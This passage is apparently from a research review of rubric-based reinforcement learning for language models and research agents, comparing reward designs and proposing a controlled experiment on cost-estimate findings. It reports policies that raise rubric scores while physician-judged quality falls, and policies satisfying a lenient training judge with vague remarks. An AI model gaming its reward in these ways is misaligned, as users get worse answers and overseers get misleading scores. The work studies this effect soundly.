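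*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria from physicians, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubrics leave too many faults unmentioned, but this paper attributes the decline more to adding up the criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missing key decision with easy points elsewhere. Grouping the same rubric criteria so that several had to be met together raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9.

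The researchers also edited the original model's answers to 300 training questions in each subject, adding correct and relevant content that no criterion required. The reward rose by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. Paraphrasing changed the medical reward by only about 1 point.

Strict matching would have given this material no credit, so either some criteria were broad enough to cover it or the judge was lenient. In practice, a rubric may therefore reward some extra findings that it doesn't list, which would encourage a policy trained on it to add more. But this credit is unreliable. In medicine, naming an item from the rubric without analysing it received about a third as much credit as adding real substance. Before training, a designer can run the same test with verified extra findings, and should include false claims of similar length to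 see whether the judge credits those too.

Both studies rely on judges that see no rubric, and such judges can disagree widely. In the science experiment of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model in 90.3% of the comparisons it decided, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%. The 37.6% win rate in the other study might be different with another panel. A count of verified extra findings would be a more direct measure than a general preference.

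### Rewards for support, coverage or both

Neither study varies how strongly the reward discourages unsupported claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Refuse to Richness*, using five rewards to train Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 4,000 prompts. Half the prompts came with a document to answer from. For each prompt, two models independently wrote a rubric of required and optional points, and a third model merged the two versions.

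The grounding reward is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 if a single one doesn't. Coverage depends mainly on the share of required points in the answer. The second reward adds two small general bonuses to grounding, one for the number of supported sentences and one for beating the original model's answer. The last two columns show the average number of factual sentences per answer, with or without support:

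| Training reward | Grounding, Qwen | Grounding, DeepSeek | Coverage, Qwen | Coverage, DeepSeek | Factual sentences, Qwen | Factual sentences, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 0.206 | 0.459 | 0.364 | 16.0 | 19.4 |
| Grounding | 0.412 | 0.512 | 0.334 | 0.163 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Grounding and general bonuses | 0.308 | 0.496 | 0.418 | 0.223 | 19.9 | 8.9 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.258 | 0.499 | 0.480 | 0.457 | 23.0 | 17.3 |
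| Grounding, rubric and preference | 0.273 | 0.382 | 0.499 | 0.461 | 24.9 | 17.8 |
| Rubric | 0.097 | 0.149 | 0.546 | 0.528 | 36.0 | 34.5 |

With the grounding reward alone, both models wrote less. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. A reward based only on checking each claim can therefore reduce the number of extra findings, even though it doesn't compare answers with a reference report.

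The general bonuses are close to a bonus for extra findings, since they reward any supported sentence whether or not it is in the rubric. They increased the number of factual sentences for Qwen but hardly at all for DeepSeek. This may be because the bonuses are small. The bonus for F supported sentences is 0.1 × log(1 + F), so going from 9 sentences to 19 adds 0.07, while a single unsupported sentence lowers the reward by 1. Adding the ten sentences therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance that any of them is unsupported is below 7%, or about 0.7% per sentence. A bonus for extra findings will have little effect if one mistake can cancel the whole reward.

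The rubric reward has no penalty for errors, and it produced the most factual sentences and the worst grounding. The worse grounding does not necessarily mean that a larger share of sentences was unsupported, because a longer answer is more likely to contain at least one unsupported sentence. On prompts with a document, Qwen's original answers averaged 9.7 factual sentences, and 45.7% of the answers were fully supported. After training on the rubric alone, the answers averaged 28.5 factual sentences, and 27.1% were fully supported. If each sentence were equally and independently likely to have support, the share of supported sentences would be 0.457^(1/9.7), or 92%, before training and 0.271^(1/28.5), or 96%, afterwards. The assumption is crude, but Wang and colleagues also report that support for individual claims changed much less than the other measures. The number of supported sentences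 may well have tripled.

For recall-style rewards, this is weak evidence against the worry. A policy that had learned to write only what the rubric lists would be unlikely to lengthen its output so much, but nobody counted how many of the new sentences fell outside the rubric, or how many were worth reading.

One row seems to show the opposite, largely because it averages different results from four benchmarks. After the DeepSeek model trained on grounding and the rubric, its average coverage rose from 0.364 to 0.457 while its average number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 17.3, as if it had replaced other content with rubric points. But sentences and coverage both rose on biographies written from a supplied article, and both fell on LongFact, a set of open factual questions.

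### Credit for single search steps

A research agent has to find something before it can write about it, and GRPO gives every search in a run the same advantage as the final report. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, use the rubric to reward individual steps as well. Their agent has two tools, one that searches the web and one that opens pages. The method works as follows:

1. When the agent opens pages, a judge compares them with each criterion and with the evidence already found for that criterion in the same run. New evidence earns 0.2 if it helps in part and 0.5 if it is direct and important. The step's total can't exceed 1.
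2. A search earns the credit of the pages it led to, plus 0.1 for each criterion that the text snippet of an unopened result supports. It has the same limit.
3. The method subtracts the average credit of all research steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It adds the result to the advantage of the whole report. The final step, in which the agent writes the report, receives only the report's advantage.

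Suppose the agent opens a page with an extra finding and nothing else useful. The judge's instructions allow credit only for evidence that advances the criterion being judged, even if other evidence helps answer the overall question. The step therefore earns 0, the same as a step that opens a broken page.

Steps with zero credit still count in the group's average, so they get a negative advantage. If half the steps in a group earn 0.5 and the other half earn nothing, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.25, and the step with the extra finding, which earns nothing, gets (0 − 0.25)/0.25 = −1. If that step belongs to a report like B, whose advantage under recall is zero, its total is also −1. Recall alone would not have made the policy more or less likely to repeat the step, but step-level credit makes it less likely. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from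 their formula.

The method works by the usual measures. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,149 questions with rubrics, with and without step-level credit. The model averaged 61.7 over four benchmarks with step-level credit and 58.2 without it. The agent trained with step-level credit also searched less as training went on, taking 13.2 turns per run in the first 40 training steps and 7.8 in the last 40, despite a small reward for making more tool calls. In an analysis of runs on the validation questions, it opened pages 365 times, compared with 668 for the agent trained without step-level credit.

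Fewer steps could mean more efficient research or a narrower search for what rubrics usually contain. Zhu and colleagues measure efficiency by how much evidence for the criteria each step finds, which can't distinguish the two. The agent's score on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark whose expert-written criteria weren't used in training, rose from 46.8 to 50.3. This favours efficiency, since the agent at least didn't lose the content these experts wanted, but their lists can be incomplete too.

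A small change would remove the penalty for discovery. The judge could have one more open item for evidence that answers part of the question but fits no criterion. This item would have its own record of what the run has already found. A page with a verified extra finding could then score 0.2 or 0.5 like any other page. If verification at every step is impractical, the method could exclude steps with extra findings from the average and give them no step-level advantage, so that only the report's score affects them.

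### An experiment to isolate the effect

None of these experiments counted verified extra findings before and after training, and none changed only what the references contain. The FORK experiments measured precision against the rubric, and the comparison of fixed and evolving criteria for DR Tulu also removed the negative criteria. A direct test would keep the questions, model and reward formula the same but remove a known kind of finding from some of the references.

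Cost estimates would be a suitable kind of finding, because it is easy to see whether a report contains one. The designer would collect 2,000 training questions and have specialists confirm a true and useful cost estimate for each. In the first version of the references, 800 references chosen at random would include the estimate. In the second version, only 400 of those 800 would include it. To keep the two versions equally long, the designer would remove one finding of another kind from 400 references in the first version.

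Because the choice is random, the policy can't predict which references include a cost estimate and can learn only how common the estimates are, 40% in one version and 20% in the other. If its F1 reaches about 0.6, the threshold for including an estimate is 30%, which lies between the two rates. A policy that maximizes F1 should therefore include cost estimates after training on the first version and omit them after training on the second, even though they are equally true and useful in both.

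The designer would train the same starting model on each version with each of three rewards: recall, F1 with reference precision, and recall with a bonus for verified extra findings. Each combination of version and reward needs at least three runs, because a difference of a few points between single runs could be chance. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, three runs with identical settings scored 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1 on the physicians' criteria.

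The trained models then write reports on new questions for which specialists have also confirmed a cost estimate. The main measure is how often a report contains it. About 350 questions per version would be enough to distinguish 40% from 30% in most cases, apart from the variation between runs. The designer should also record:

- the number of other verified extra findings in each report
- the number of different publishers among its sources, and the sources' median age
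- the number of searches and of pages opened

These measurements should use a different judge from the one that supplied the reward. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. If a policy has learned to satisfy its training judge with vague remarks about cost, that judge could credit its reports with estimates they don't contain.

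The possible results have different meanings:

| Result on the new questions | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| With F1, estimates are rarer after training on the second version, but with the bonus they are equally common after both | The worry is justified, and the bonus helps |
| With every reward, estimates are equally common after both versions, and the confidence interval rules out a drop of more than 5 points | The worry is unfounded for this kind of finding |
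| Estimates become rarer than in the untrained model's reports, by the same amount after both versions | Something else, such as pressure to write less, is narrowing the reports |
| Estimates become more common than in the untrained model's reports, by the same amount after both versions | The policy has learned to research better in general |

If estimates do become rarer, a further test can show why. The designer gives all the trained models the same stored pages, including one with the estimate, and has them write reports without searching. If some models still include the estimate less often than others, they have learned to leave out what they read. If that difference disappears, those models have stopped looking for estimates, which is harder to fix because checking a report can't recover a page the model never opened.

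The full design takes 18 training runs. In Zhu and colleagues' work, one run of 200 steps without step-level credit took 75 hours on 16 accelerators, so 18 would take about 56 days on the same hardware. The six runs with F1 would take 19 days and should come first because the predicted effect is strongest there. If they show no difference, there is much less reason to do the other twelve. If they show a difference, the designer should repeat the test with recent results instead of cost estimates, because recent results take more searching to find and a policy may stop pursuing them sooner.
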